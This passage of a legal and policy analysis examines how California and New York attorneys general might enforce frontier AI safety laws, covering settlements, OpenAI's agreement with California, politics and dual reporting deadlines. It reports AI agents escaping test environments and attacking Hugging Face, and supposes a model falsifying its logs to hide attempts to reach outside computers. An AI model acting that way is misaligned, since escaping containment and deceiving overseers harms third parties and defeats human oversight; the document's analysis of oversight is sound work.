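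That rule could spare New York a difficult argument between experts. Suppose a developer promises to report how many attempts its model had at each test, then publishes a risk summary without that number. Attorney General James would need to prove only the omission, and the developer would have to show that its summary did not mislead anyone. But she would still have to file a new case, because no court had ordered the developer to do anything.

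An assurance might also help James seek penalties up to the RAISE Act's $3 million cap for a "subsequent" violation. A developer that had admitted nothing could argue that nobody established a first violation. James could prevent that dispute by having the developer agree in the assurance that any later breach counts as subsequent.

A consent decree settles a lawsuit already under way, when each side may have seen some of the other's evidence. If California settles with OpenAI, the agreement will probably take this form, although a California court would call it a stipulated judgment too. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the suit would force the company to adopt monitoring systems and secure testing environments. The Los Angeles Times reported that OpenAI has already promised more isolated test environments and more spending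 on intervention, so a settlement could turn voluntary measures into court-ordered ones. The two sides appear not to have announced a settlement by early December 2026.

### OpenAI's 2025 agreement with California

The nearest precedent for a settlement with a frontier developer is a 2025 agreement between OpenAI and California Attorney General Rob Bonta, reached without a lawsuit. OpenAI's nonprofit parent wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. Bonta could object because his office supervises charitable assets in the state. The agreement contains no accusation against OpenAI, admission or penalty, although CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) described it as settling an investigation.

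The two sides dated the document, the California Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), 27 October. Its main safety and security terms are these:

- On safety and security issues, the corporation's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit, and OpenAI must give it a contractual right to approve the corporation's safety and security actions.
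- The committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
- The committee's chair may not sit on the corporation's board but can attend all its meetings and must receive its safety information.
- OpenAI must tell the attorney general in advance of any material change to the committee's authority.
- OpenAI must continue to take measures to reduce risks to teenagers and others.

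Other terms protect the nonprofit's control. The nonprofit appoints and can remove the corporation's directors, and the corporation must give it the staff, technology and research access it reasonably needs. Within a year, one more director besides the committee's chair had to serve only on the nonprofit's board. At least once a year, the corporation must publish a report on its progress towards the mission.

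OpenAI's senior executives must also be available to meet with the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee must be available twice a year. OpenAI must give 21 days' notice before it approves a change of control, alters the corporation's mission or moves its headquarters out of California. The attorney general can hire experts to review those transactions at the nonprofit's expense.

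In return, Bonta agreed not to object to the restructuring, provided that OpenAI had given him accurate and complete information. The agreement has no end date, and neither side can terminate it alone. Disputes go to the San Francisco Superior Court.

Delaware reviewed the same restructuring because OpenAI is incorporated there. Its attorney general, Kathy Jennings, worked closely with Bonta's staff, according to JD Supra's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments*, and issued a "Statement of No Objection" with similar conditions. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists advance notice of significant governance changes among those conditions. Delaware can therefore also complain if OpenAI weakens the committee, though either document alone would have imposed most of the same duties.

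Critics doubted the agreements from the start. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. The advocacy coalition Not For Private Gain, in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), called the outcome contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but a substantial improvement on the company's first proposal.

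### What the agreement gave California in 2026

When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the agreement gave Bonta a right to meetings but no right to an incident report or test logs. OpenAI had to provide "timely information about its operations" before the meetings, which could cover a major incident but is vague enough to dispute. Bonta's power to hire experts at OpenAI's expense did not help, because it covers only the corporate transactions that require notice. He had to rely on a subpoena.

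The Safety and Security Committee had more power than Bonta. Its remit includes model development, so it could have demanded safeguards for the tests. Not For Private Gain (2026) reports that OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June but advised that stopping it was unnecessary. After agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched the server and resumed cyber evaluations three days later. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about any of this beforehand.

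The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's change from its original nonprofit mission, that the committee had twice formally requested delays to models. But the agreement, which authorizes the committee to intervene, does not define when it must. To prove a breach over the July tests, Bonta would probably have to show that directors put money ahead of the mission, or that OpenAI denied the committee its agreed role. To show either, he would need board papers.

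OpenAI met the requirement that was easiest to check. It appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to the nonprofit's board on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaigners' review of the agreement's first year. The review also criticised the other nine directors for sitting on both boards. Setting a deadline and a required number of directors evidently worked, but it is still hard to tell whether the committee's oversight was adequate.

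The agreement also had little visible effect on OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. Not For Private Gain found that, as of September 2026, OpenAI had not revised the framework since April 2025, and that the framework did not mention the committee's power to stop a release. A settlement under SB 53 could avoid this by requiring the developer to add each new commitment to the framework the law requires, because breaking the commitment would then risk a penalty.

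The agreement left Bonta free to sue, since it reserves all his rights and does not limit either side in other litigation. His November lawsuit seeks penalties and broad court orders that the agreement does not provide. Earlier in the year, a coalition that included Economic Security California had asked him to revisit the deal before OpenAI sold shares to the public, according to a press release from the Economic Security Project. He could argue that OpenAI gave him incomplete information in 2025, but a judge would be reluctant to unwind a restructuring that investors have relied on for a year.

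### Settlements over AI accuracy and testing

Smaller AI companies have accepted settlement terms that would better suit a case about a false safety claim. In September 2024 Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton settled with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose generative AI summarised patients' conditions for hospital staff. Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate", or rate of serious factual errors, of less than one in 100,000. Paxton alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate and might have misled hospitals.

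Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty. For five years, it must define any performance measure it advertises and explain how it calculated the result, or hire an independent auditor to substantiate its claims. It must also warn customers about known harmful uses. A similar term could stop a frontier developer from publishing a test score without disclosing how many attempts produced it.

The FTC reached a comparable settlement in 2025 with Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. Workado claimed 98 per cent accuracy, but the FTC said independent testing on general content had found only 53 per cent. The company agreed to keep the evidence behind future accuracy claims, email affected customers about the settlement and file compliance reports for several years. Frontier developers could agree to the same record-keeping duty in a settlement, and that duty would fill a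 gap in SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

Massachusetts went further in a July 2025 settlement with Earnest Operations, a student-loan company. The attorney general alleged that Earnest had not tested its AI lending model for discriminatory effects. The company paid $2.5 million and agreed to written rules for managing its models, regular testing and reports to the state. The testing requirement would also suit a developer that skipped an evaluation. But developers testing for catastrophic risk have to predict something that has never happened, whereas lenders can measure discrimination in actual lending decisions.

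An agency can abandon an AI settlement early. In December 2025 the FTC cancelled its 2024 order against Rytr, a writing tool that could generate fake customer reviews, after new leadership reconsidered the case. New York's attorney general could likewise release a company from an assurance, but would need a judge to end a court judgment.

### Whether monitors and repeat-violation terms work

Facebook's settlements with the FTC are the best-known test of outside assessors. Under an order that became final in 2012, the company had to have an outside assessor review its privacy programme every two years for 20 years. The accounting firm PwC told the FTC that Facebook's controls had worked effectively between February 2015 and February 2017. During that period, Facebook learned that Cambridge Analytica had obtained its users' data.

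In an April 2018 study of such orders, the lawyer Megan Gray argued that the assessments often relied on what a company's managers said instead of on independent testing. The FTC's 2019 settlement with Facebook addressed that weakness by requiring a new assessor to gather evidence independently. Facebook also paid $5 billion to settle allegations that it had broken the earlier order. In 2023 the FTC accused the company of further breaches, citing gaps that the assessor had found. Facebook's parent, Meta, disputed the accusations. The stronger assessor apparently detected more, but the FTC's accusations suggest that the company still did not fully comply.

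Penalties for repeat violations have a similarly mixed record. Twitter accepted an FTC order over data security in 2011. From 2013 to 2019, it collected phone numbers and email addresses for account security and also used them to target advertisements, for which it paid a $150 million penalty in 2022. Google paid $22.5 million in 2012 for tracking users of Apple's Safari browser, less than a year after accepting a privacy order.

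Those three cases may make settlements look less effective than they are, because companies that obey an order seldom make the news. Still, the threat of a later penalty did not prevent alleged breaches at three large companies. A developer under SB 53 would also have less to fear from a second violation than an FTC defendant did, because the FTC usually cannot seek a penalty for a first deceptive practice, while SB 53 allows $1 million for a first violation.

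A monitor who answers to a judge may achieve more, even if the company resists. After Apple lost a 2013 trial over e-book price fixing, the judge appointed a monitor to review its antitrust training and policies. Apple fought the appointment and complained about the fees. Two years later the Justice Department recommended ending the monitorship, saying that Apple had adopted meaningful policies, although it had never fully cooperated. This assessment is evidence that Apple's procedures improved, but it doesn't show how Apple would have priced books without them.

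An assessor of an AI developer should read original test logs, report directly to the state and have enough technical skill to notice a missing test. OpenAI would struggle to object in principle because, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, it wrote to California's governor after the Hugging Face attack in favour of adding independent audits to the rules under SB 53.

### An illustrative settlement

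Suppose a developer claims in a system card that outside experts tested whether its new model would help with biological weapons, when they had tested only an earlier version. The settlement outlined below is hypothetical.

| Term | What the developer would agree to |
|---|---|
| Form | A complaint and stipulated judgment under SB 53 and the UCL, without an admission of liability but with an agreed account of which version the experts tested |
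| Payment | $500,000, half the SB 53 maximum for one violation |
| Corrected publication | Correct the system card within 10 days and email the correction to customers |
| Missing test | Have outside experts test the released version within 60 days and publish a summary |
| Independent assessor | For two years, let an assessor compare every published claim about testing with the original logs |
| Reports | Send the state a compliance report every six months, signed by a named executive |
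| Framework changes | Give 21 days' notice before weakening a testing commitment |
| Test records | Keep evaluation logs for five years |
| Repeat violation | Pay $250,000 for each later false claim about testing, in addition to any new SB 53 penalty |
| End date | Three years for the reports and notice duty; no end date for the ban on false claims |

The developer would probably bargain hardest over the requirement for an assessor, who could easily cost more than the penalty. It would also worry about giving an outsider the logs of unreleased models. The attorney general could offer inspection at the developer's offices and a right to reject an assessor who works for a competitor. But the assessor should send each report to the state and the developer at the same time, so that managers cannot edit it first.

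The notice term improves on SB 53's 30-day rule, which lets a developer release a model before publishing the weaker framework. Advance notice would give the attorney general time to object, but the developer could still go ahead unless the settlement also gave the state a veto.

A developer might refuse these settlement terms and litigate instead, because it has so little at stake under SB 53. The state would have more leverage under the UCL if the developer had emailed the false claim to thousands of customers.

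### The law that settlements leave untested

The legal scholar Owen Fiss argued in *Against Settlement* (1984) that courts exist partly to interpret the law for everyone, and that they cannot do so when the parties settle. His objection is especially strong for SB 53 and the RAISE Act because they are new and apply to few companies. If the first developer sued over a misleading risk summary settles for $500,000, no judge will have decided whether the state could require the summary, who has to prove good faith or how to count the violations.

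Judges rarely make the parties answer those questions publicly. In 2011 Judge Jed Rakoff rejected a $285 million settlement between the Securities and Exchange Commission and Citigroup, partly because the bank had admitted nothing and he had no established facts to assess the deal with. An appeals court reversed him in 2014. It held that a judge should check whether such a settlement is fair and reasonable, without requiring the agency to prove its allegations.

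Settlements can still guide other companies. Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog argued in *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014) that privacy lawyers study FTC settlements much as they study court decisions. Other frontier developers could read a California complaint filed with a stipulated judgment to learn which promise the state considered broken and what correction it expected. But the complaint would contain only the attorney general's interpretation, which a company that had agreed to pay would have had little reason to dispute.

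The state could reduce this problem by insisting that settlements include agreed facts, as in the illustration, even if the developer denied breaking the law. Other developers could then see what conduct led to the payment. They would still not know whether the law required it, and a developer with a strong constitutional defence might be the first to test that in court.

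## How elections and politics affect the decision to sue

An attorney general can also leave the law untested by never filing a case. SB 53 and the RAISE Act each give one elected official prosecutorial discretion, the power to choose which violations to pursue. If California's attorney general learns of a false risk summary and does nothing, nobody else can seek the $1 million penalty. Other plaintiffs might sue under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), but they would first have to find out about the summary, which is confidential.

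Courts rarely order an official to sue. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the US Supreme Court held that judges should not normally review a federal agency's refusal to enforce a law, partly because the agency must decide how to use its limited staff. State judges are similarly reluctant to direct state prosecutors. California's constitution tells the attorney general to see that state laws are "uniformly and adequately enforced", but it would be very hard to turn that phrase into an order to sue a particular developer.

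### Who can object when nothing happens

Legislators can question the attorney general at budget hearings, set aside money for AI enforcement, or give another agency the power to impose penalties, but they cannot order a lawsuit. New York's governor can go a little further, because section 63(8) of the Executive Law lets her direct the attorney general to inquire into a matter of public safety, though an inquiry need not end in a case.

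The companies these laws regulate also help elect legislators. Jefferson Public Radio's *After Silicon Valley spending spree, more moderate Democrats are heading to California's* (2026) reports that Silicon Valley companies and investors spent at least $50 million on California races, much of it to help moderate Democrats beat union-backed opponents. One committee, California Leads, spent $17 million, mostly from Meta and Google. At least nine business-backed Democrats won. California Leads says it does not advocate for any particular issue. The new members may favour strict enforcement, but they would at least listen to a developer that wanted a smaller budget for AI cases.

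Journalists can embarrass an attorney general's office that ignores a public complaint, as they might have done if Bonta had taken no action over Hugging Face. They can put much less pressure on the office when a developer fails to submit a confidential summary.

### The November 2026 elections

Voters re-elected both attorneys general, who are Democrats, on 3 November 2026.

In California, Rob Bonta led the Republican Michael Gates with 63.8 per cent of the vote when officials had counted about 60 per cent of the expected ballots, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Democrats sweep California’s down-ballot races but one remains too close to call* (2026). The state will certify the result by 11 December. In New York, Letitia James led the Republican Saritha Komatireddy by 60.2 to 39.8 per cent with 86 per cent counted, according to WAMC's *New York Attorney General James wins reelection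 to third term* (2026). James had nearly 59 per cent in a later unofficial count, according to NewsBreak's *Thomas DiNapoli and Letitia James Win Re-Election to State Offices*.

These comfortable wins are poor evidence of what voters think about AI enforcement. Bonta's share of the vote was the same as that of Fiona Ma, the Democrat running for lieutenant governor, and within one percentage point of the secretary of state's. Kim Nalder, who directs a voter-education project at Sacramento State University, told the Los Angeles Times that people know little about most of these offices and rely on party labels. If she is right, Bonta could have ignored SB 53 and received about the same share.

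Neither Bonta nor James made frontier AI central to their campaign. Bonta emphasised gun violence, consumer protection, reproductive rights and his legal battles with the Trump administration, according to CBS News' *California attorney general race pits Rob Bonta against Michael Gates*. James campaigned on protecting New Yorkers from federal cuts and immigration crackdowns.

Bonta cannot run for attorney general again, because California limits the office to two terms and he has now won both. New York has no such limit, so James could run again in 2030.

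### What Bonta and James have said about frontier AI

Bonta presents AI enforcement as ordinary law enforcement. When he sued OpenAI, he wrote that California values innovation but demands "innovation that follows the law", Engadget reported. He has taken a harder tone about children. In August 2025 he joined 43 other attorneys general in warning 12 AI companies that he would hold them accountable if their chatbots harmed minors, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Warns AI Companies*.

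James has said more about catastrophic risk in particular. In September 2026 she led 26 attorneys general in asking Congress to regulate AI development, saying that reports of agents "breaking containment" had shocked the nation. Formosa Deportiva's *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI*, which reprints an ABC News story, quotes the letter as saying that the group was already working to hold frontier labs accountable under existing state laws. The letter, her appeal to whistleblowers and the new ASSET Unit make it hard for her to do nothing if a developer plainly breaks the RAISE Act in 2027.

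Both offices have other demands on their lawyers. Bonta filed his 100th lawsuit against the second Trump administration on 15 October 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Filipino American Rob Bonta Wins California AG Race After 100th Lawsuit* (2026). That is slightly more than one a week since January 2025. His office has settled nine privacy cases under the CCPA in more than six years. Lawsuits and settlements involve different work, and other states share many of the suits against the administration, but the contrast suggests how the office acts when its leader considers a subject urgent.

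### Money from AI companies

AI companies have given little directly to Bonta's campaign but much more to the national groups that help elect attorneys general. *AI Companies Are Funding the AGs Investigating Them* (Moore, 2026) found that large technology companies developing AI had given more than $2 million to the Democratic and Republican attorneys general associations since the start of 2025. The amounts below come from Moore's account of their filings up to July 2026.

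| Company | To the Democratic association | To the Republican association |
|---|---|---|
| Google | $300,000 | At least $250,000 |
| Amazon | $280,000 | At least $125,000 |
| Meta | $205,000 | At least $200,000 |
| OpenAI | $200,000 | $75,000 |
| xAI | $25,000 | None reported |
| Anthropic | None reported | $250,000 |

Google, Amazon and Meta each gave equal amounts to the two associations in the second quarter of 2026, so they were probably trying to stay on good terms with whoever holds the office rather than help one party win. xAI gave its $25,000 to the Democratic group while it was suing Bonta over the training-data law and he was investigating its chatbot, Grok.

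OpenAI had donated to both associations, and attorneys general from both parties still sued it. This is weak evidence that donations have no effect, because nobody can observe which cases officials would have brought without them.

Groups that favour AI regulation give too. Bonta had raised about $2.74 million by late July, according to CalMatters' *Direct Contributions*, and $19,600 of it came from a committee sponsored by Encode. That is the advocacy group whose general counsel had disputed OpenAI's reading of its own safety policy. The gift was the most that an ordinary donor can give for a primary and a general election combined, but it was only 0.7 per cent of Bonta's total. Outside groups had spent about $23,000 to support him, and no AI super PAC was among them. (A super PAC may spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with the candidate.)

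The larger sums of AI money went into other races. Leading the Future, a super PAC network that wants federal law to override state AI laws, spent more than $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, co-author of the RAISE Act, in a congressional primary, according to the Revolving Door Project. He lost by just over 4,000 votes. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife have given the network $25 million, as Moore reports. On the other side, Public First Action, a nonprofit that supports AI safety rules, had more than $50 million in April, and its only disclosed donor was Anthropic, which had given $20 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

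Anthropic also gave $900,000 to California Democratic committees and voter-turnout efforts just before the November election, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Anthropic's $900,000 California Democrats donation explained* (2026). Two weeks later, Bonta sued OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. The money did not go to his campaign, and there is no evidence that it influenced him. The donation still looks awkward, because Anthropic has the same duties under SB 53 as OpenAI and its agents have also escaped from tests.

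### California's dependence on the industry

California relies heavily on income tax from rich people, many of whom work in technology or invest in it. The top 1 per cent of earners pay 40 to 50 per cent of the state's income tax in most years. In November 2025 the Legislative Analyst's Office linked strong tax receipts to investors' enthusiasm for AI, but still expected a deficit of about $18 billion in the next budget.

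A stock-market listing by one large developer could strongly affect whether California sues it. If the developer's Californian employees sold shares for a gain of $10 billion and paid the top state rate of 13.3 per cent, the state would collect about $1.3 billion, as much as the governor proposed to spend on the entire Department of Justice in 2026–27. A maximum SB 53 penalty of $1 million is tiny by comparison, so on purely financial grounds the state would do better not to sue.

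However, the attorney general does not have to balance the budget. The pressure to protect tax revenue falls first on the governor and the legislature, who decide how much money his office gets. Xavier Becerra, who will become governor in January 2027, is a former attorney general. *Becerra backers with business in Sacramento spend tens of millions* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Meta gave nearly $1.2 million to groups backing his campaign, and that his spokesman said he would not weigh contributions when making policy. Fear of losing tax revenue evidently did not stop Bonta from suing OpenAI only a month after Reuters had described the company as preparing for a public listing.

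### What research finds about elected attorneys general

Several attorneys general in California and New York have gone on to win other statewide offices. In California, all four of Bonta's predecessors since 1999 did so: Bill Lockyer as treasurer, Kamala Harris as a US senator, and Jerry Brown and Becerra as governor. In New York, Eliot Spitzer and Andrew Cuomo went straight from attorney general to governor.

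NNY360's *AG Letitia James declares victory* reports that James began a campaign for governor and dropped it, and that her opponent in 2022 accused her of using the office as a jumping-off point. Bonta considered running for governor and twice decided against it. He said he could do more against Trump as attorney general, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California Atty. Gen. Rob Bonta opts against running for governor. Again* (2026).

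We cannot tell from careers like these which cases an attorney general would have brought without political ambition. Ambition could encourage a lawsuit, because a famous defendant brings publicity, or discourage one, because a candidate for governor needs donors and many of the richest donors in California own technology shares.

The evidence on partisanship is better. *Litigating State Interests* (Margaret Lemos and Kevin Quinn, 2015) examines the friend-of-the-court briefs that states filed in US Supreme Court cases from 1979 to 2013. For the first twenty years, the party mix of the attorneys general who signed a brief together was much like that of a random sample of those in office. After 2000 the groups became clearly more partisan, especially among Republicans. States filed opposing briefs in only 6 per cent of cases, but in those they tended to divide by party.

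Lawsuits against the federal government have followed the same trend. Paul Nolette, a political scientist at Marquette University, counted about 160 suits by groups of states during Trump's first term, roughly twice as many as in Barack Obama's eight years. Cases against companies have remained more mixed by party. The $17 billion Meta settlement had the support of 51 attorneys general, including members of both parties.

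There is less direct evidence on donations to attorneys general. In 2014 Eric Lipton of the New York Times reported that a lawyer for the drink 5-Hour Energy, whose firm had contributed to the campaigns of Missouri's attorney general, Chris Koster, approached him at a Democratic fundraising event. Koster then had his office withdraw from a multistate investigation of the drink. He denied that the money had influenced him, and one case cannot show how often donations affect such decisions.

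The strongest experiment on donor influence was done in Congress. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2016) worked with a political group that asked 191 congressional offices for meetings between legislators and local campaign donors. The group told randomly chosen offices that the attendees were donors and told the rest only that they were constituents. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when they were told the attendees were donors. The study measured access to officials and did not test whether donors can get an investigation closed.

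Maria Correia (2014) found that companies with stronger political connections, through donations and lobbying, were less likely to face enforcement action by the federal Securities and Exchange Commission and paid lower penalties when they did. Companies that donate differ from others in many ways, so the donations may not be the cause. If attorneys general behave similarly, the effect would be hard to see in a public lawsuit like Bonta's. It would occur in unpublicized decisions, such as when an official decides after a friendly meeting that a late report does not deserve a penalty.

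### Whether party explains the actions of 2026

Republican attorneys general were among the most active in suing AI companies, even though President Trump opposes state AI regulation. This suggests that party politics does not decide who sues.

| Month in 2026 | Action | Attorneys general | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Florida sues OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman | One Republican | ChatGPT's effects on children and other users |
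| June | New York subpoenas OpenAI for a coalition | Reportedly 42, from both parties | Treatment of minors, advertising, users' data |
| August | Letter telling OpenAI to stop the tests behind the attack | 15 Republicans | Hugging Face |
| September | Letter asking Congress to regulate AI | 26, including one Republican | Agents escaping control |
| October | Eight states sue OpenAI separately | Seven Republicans and one Democrat | ChatGPT's effects on children and other users |
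| November | California sues OpenAI | One Democrat | Hugging Face and other escapes |

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, brought the first state lawsuit against OpenAI. He accused the company of suppressing internal warnings and marketing a dangerous product to children, according to his office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. He later asked for an injunction.

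Republican attorneys general also responded quickly to the Hugging Face attack. By 3 August, 13 days after OpenAI announced it, 15 of them had written to Altman. *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records* (Mack, 2026) describes all the signatories as Republicans, although some of their states, such as Pennsylvania and Kansas, had Democratic governors. They wanted OpenAI to preserve its records, protect whistleblowers and stop the tests until it could show they were safe, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

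Steve Marshall of Alabama, one of the 15, opened an investigation later that month and called the attack an "AI lab leak", according to Reuters' *US state launches probe into OpenAI after AI agent hacks Hugging Face* (2026). Bonta's investigation did not become public until September.

Party did affect whom the attorneys general worked with. The September letter to Congress was barely bipartisan. *Connecticut and Other States Urge Congress to Regulate AI* (Connecticut Daily Intel, 2026) lists one Republican among the 26 signatories, apparently Oklahoma's attorney general, the only person to sign both letters. The October lawsuits had the reverse balance, with Arizona's Kris Mayes as the only Democrat.

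Party also seems to have affected what the attorneys general asked for. The mostly Democratic group wanted Congress to act, a position that would have put Republicans at odds with the president. The Republicans made demands of the company. When Kris Kobach of Kansas sued in October, he said "we are not going to hold our breath" for Congress, according to the Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*.

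A developer therefore can't count on a Republican attorney general to leave it alone. It is harder to predict what a Republican in Bonta's or James's office would do with SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because none of the Republican actions enforced a frontier safety law and almost all concerned a scandal already in the news.

### Cases that win votes and cases that don't

Attorneys general cooperate most widely over children. Forty-four signed the August 2025 letter about chatbots and minors, and *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general* (Lyn, 2026) reports that 42 joined the June 2026 subpoena. The two letters prompted by escaping agents had 15 and 26 signatories and together covered 40 jurisdictions, which suggests that concern about dangerous agents is almost as widespread but has not produced the same cooperation. Signing a letter takes little effort, so these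 figures are better evidence of what officials want to be seen opposing than of where they will commit staff.

When Brenna Bird of Iowa sued in October, she said that OpenAI was "hurting kids" and "lying to Iowans". An attorney general would probably find it hard to make an equally effective statement about a company that failed to send the Office of Emergency Services its second-quarter risk summary, because such a breach has no victim who can appear at a press conference.

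Public distrust of AI may do little to change this, because it apparently does not decide many votes. Jefferson Public Radio notes that almost all the candidates backed by the new technology-funded committees won, even though voters broadly distrust AI.

Attorneys general can still raise frontier safety as part of a more popular case. In October the eight states asked judges to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that those models share human values, according to Reuters' *Eight US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026). The states attached this demand to ordinary consumer-protection claims, though it has little to do with teenagers using a chatbot and goes well beyond anything in SB 53 or the RAISE Act. A judge may well reject it for that reason.

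### OpenAI's complaint that California singled it out

OpenAI's complaint that Bonta singled it out has some basis. Anthropic and Meta have reported similar incidents, and by early December Bonta had apparently not announced a lawsuit against either company. The nonprofits that sued in November named five developers.

Bonta has a good answer, because OpenAI's agents carried out the most serious known attack, and an office with the resources for only one large case would sensibly sue over that attack. The case could also produce a ruling that the office's lawyers could use against other developers.

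The complaint would probably fail as a legal defence. In *Murgia v. Municipal Court* (1975), a criminal case, the California Supreme Court required defendants to show that the authorities had deliberately singled them out for an improper reason. A company in a civil case would probably need similar proof, and being sued before other possible defendants is not enough. Evidence that Bonta had spared a rival because of its donations might meet the standard, but none has emerged.

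The timing doesn't make Bonta's motives clear either. He filed the suit 13 days after the election, too late to win votes with it, but he had made his subpoena public a month before polling day.

Defenders of this kind of discretion argue convincingly that a small office has to leave most violations alone. They also argue that an elected official should choose which ones to pursue because voters can remove him, but this argument is much weaker in California, where Bonta cannot run again and people choose an attorney general largely by party.

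Critics worry that an attorney general with so few possible defendants will reward friends and punish enemies. There are perhaps six frontier developers, several of which give money to politicians, and every choice of defendant helps or hurts a competitor. An odd choice would be harder to notice under a privacy law that covers thousands of businesses. The 2026 record contains no proven case of favouritism, but favouritism would be hard to detect because an attorney general who closes an investigation does not normally have to announce it.

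The Federal Trade Commission sometimes publishes a letter explaining why it has ended an inquiry. Bonta and James could do the same for SB 53 and the RAISE Act, with trade secrets removed. They would lose some freedom to drop a weak case quietly, but a developer they sued could compare its treatment with its rivals'.

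## When California and New York pursue the same developer

The attorneys general of California and New York can both sue a developer over the same incident, and New York's can sue even if California's decides not to. SB 53 and the RAISE Act each require a developer to report to an office in the state that enacted the law, and reporting to one state does not excuse the developer from reporting to the other.

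### One incident and two deadlines

Suppose a large frontier developer uses an unreleased frontier model for coding at its offices in San Francisco and New York. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, an engineer finds that the model has been falsifying its activity logs to hide attempts to reach outside computers. Nobody was testing it for deception, and the attempts demonstrate a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Both laws define a critical safety incident in the same words, and this qualifies under each.

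| Day | Date | Event or deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 March | Engineer finds the false logs and managers agree that deception is the likely explanation |
| 1 | 2 March | Last day to warn an appropriate authority, if death or serious injury is imminent |
| 3 | 4 March | New York report due by 9 a.m. |
| 9 | 10 March | Safety team rules out a software fault |
| 15 | 16 March | California report due, if the developer discovered the incident on day 0 |
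| 24 | 25 March | California report due, if the developer discovered the incident only on day 9 |

New York's 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident occurred or has a reasonable belief that one did. The developer might argue that the "or" lets it choose the later starting point, which would give it until day 12. A judge would probably reject that argument, because it would leave the reasonable-belief test with almost no effect. National Law Review advises companies to keep checking, as they investigate, whether they already have a reasonable belief.

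California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident. Alston & Bird interpret this as covering only events the developer definitely knows about, which would support the deadline of day 24. The attorney general would answer that the engineer discovered the incident on day 0 and the safety team only confirmed it.

A developer that reports to New York on day 3 must explain why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident. It would then struggle to argue in California that it had discovered nothing by that day, so its California report would be due by day 18 at the latest. The developer could call the incident "suspected", but a suspicion strong enough to meet New York's test is close to a discovery.

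The safest course is to send the same text to both states on day 3, since they require the same brief contents and accept later amendments.

### What a missed report could cost

| What the developer does | Maximum penalty in California | Maximum penalty in New York |
|---|---|---|
| Reports to both states on day 3 | None | None |
| Reports only to New York, on day 3 | $1 million | None |
| Reports only to California, on day 14 | None | $1 million |
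| Reports to neither state | $1 million | $1 million |

These figures cover only the missed reports and assume the developer has no earlier violations. New York's maximum rises to $3 million for a subsequent violation. If the developer also failed to follow its framework or lied about the incident, each state could seek further penalties.

Both states can let developers follow a designated federal reporting standard instead of the state's own, but neither accepts another state's standard. Under the text published by the New York State Senate, a developer that uses the federal option must send DIGIT a copy of each federal report when it submits the original. SB 53 has no such requirement, so a developer that reported only to a federal agency could comply in California and still violate New York's law.

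### How one state can use a report to the other

Reports can pass more easily from New York to California than the other way. DIGIT may send incident reports and internal-use summaries to "other governmental entities", which is broad enough to include California's attorney general. He might hear about an incident from New York before California's Office of Emergency Services told him. The closest match in SB 53's list of recipients, as AGORA reproduces it, is "appropriate state agencies". In a California statute, that phrase most naturally means California's agencies, so a developer could object if the Office of Emergency Services sent its report to New York.

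Both laws exempt these reports from public-records requests. New York's exemption continues after DIGIT shares a report, but New York cannot control how California applies its own records law. California would have to rely on other exemptions, such as the one for the attorney general's investigation files. DIGIT could ask for a confidentiality agreement before sending anything.

Those exemptions do not stop an attorney general from using a report in court or from subpoenaing the developer's copy of what it sent to the other state. Courts in both states generally admit a company's own statements as evidence against it.

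If the developer reported only to California, on day 14, that report would show that the developer believed by then that an incident had occurred, so its New York report would have been due by day 17 at the latest. To prove that the New York report was due on day 3, Attorney General James would need the engineer's messages or similar records, because a report must include the date of the incident but not the date the developer learned of it.

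### Why paying one state does not protect a developer from the other

The constitutional ban on double jeopardy would not stop New York from penalizing a developer that had already paid a penalty to California. The US Supreme Court held in *Hudson v. United States* (1997) that the ban applies only to criminal punishments, which normally do not include civil penalties. Even in criminal cases, two states can punish the same act because each is a separate sovereign. In *Heath v. Alabama* (1985), the Court allowed Alabama to try a man and sentence him to death for arranging his wife's murder, although he had already pleaded guilty to the killing in Georgia and received a life sentence.

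A developer that reports to neither state breaches two separate duties, one to each state's office. The duties in each act apply in addition to those under other laws. If the breach is a single false statement on a website, each act still prohibits it separately.

A court judgment normally binds only the parties to the case. New York would not be a party to California's lawsuit, so it would keep its own claim even if California settled for a small amount or lost at trial.

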